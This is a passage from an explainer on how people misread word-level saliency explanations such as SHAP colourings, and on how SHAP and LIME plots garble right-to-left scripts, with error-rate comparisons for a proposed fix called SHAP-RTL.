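- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because they have a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences seemed less important.
- Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important than their colour indicated.
- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

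The effect of word length also appeared in a German fact-checking version and in a version with real attributions from integrated gradients. Replacing coloured text with bar charts removed the effect. TransSHAP's bar chart may also avoid it, although its survey didn't test for this.

The effect of sentiment is more troubling, because it suggests that people mix the classifier's reasons with their own. One participant rated a strongly coloured full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important. If the classifier had relied on punctuation, this reader would have discounted the most informative part of the explanation. Readers may be least willing to believe surprising attributions, which are the most likely to reveal a shortcut.

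The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to readers. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), 64 people rated words with random colours and 36 rated words coloured by SHAP values from a transformer. The texts were Wikipedia sentences, which contain many fixed phrases such as "New York". With random colours, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important than its own colour implied, while a strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour could make a word seem less important.

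Neighbouring words also affected the ratings in the SHAP version, but differently. Within a phrase, the word on the right could raise or lower the rating, depending on how strongly SHAP had scored the rated word. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep presenting scores word by word. Readers take in phrases, so they may misinterpret even exact Shapley values for single tokens.

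### Plots in right-to-left languages

All these experiments assume that people can at least read the words on the plot. For Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, Zia and Malik found that they often can't. The attributions are correct, but SHAP and LIME pass the labels to Matplotlib, a general plotting library for Python, which until recently handled these scripts badly. There are three separate faults:

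- Direction: the letters of a word appear in reverse order.
- Shaping: letters that should join up appear as separate, isolated forms. This affects Arabic, Persian and Urdu but not Hebrew, whose letters don't join.
- Layout: the chart still runs from left to right, with labels on the side that the reader reaches last.

To measure the first two, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as plot labels and ran text-recognition software on them. They calculated the error rate as the number of single-character changes needed to turn the software's output into the original word, divided by the word's length. A perfect label scores 0. If the output for "stop" were "pots", all four letters would need changing, so the error rate would be 1 even though every letter was drawn correctly.

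They compared the default labels with a common workaround, which reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting, and with their own correction, SHAP-RTL. It draws each label with software designed for complex scripts, in a font suited to the language, and places it on the plot as an image. The attributions don't change. The error rates were:

| Language | Default, Matplotlib 3.10.8 | Workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Workaround, 3.11.0 | SHAP-RTL, both versions |
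|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

The workaround fails for Urdu because it substitutes special characters that the usual Urdu font lacks. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixed most of the default problem but broke the workaround, because it reorders text the workaround has already reordered. Anyone who upgrades without removing the workaround gets unreadable plots and no error message.

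SHAP-RTL works with both versions. Its remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mainly from the recognition software, which makes mistakes with those scripts even when the text is drawn correctly. Screen readers also can't read labels stored as images.

The error rate measures what software can recover rather than what people understand. Zia and Malik describe the default Hebrew labels as readable but reversed, despite an error rate of 0.842. They have not yet tested the corrected plots with native readers, and the plots still use a left-to-right layout.

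They also used linear classifiers with whole words as features. With BERT, someone would first have to combine the attributions of each word's pieces, because a fragment of an Arabic-script word has no valid form on its own.
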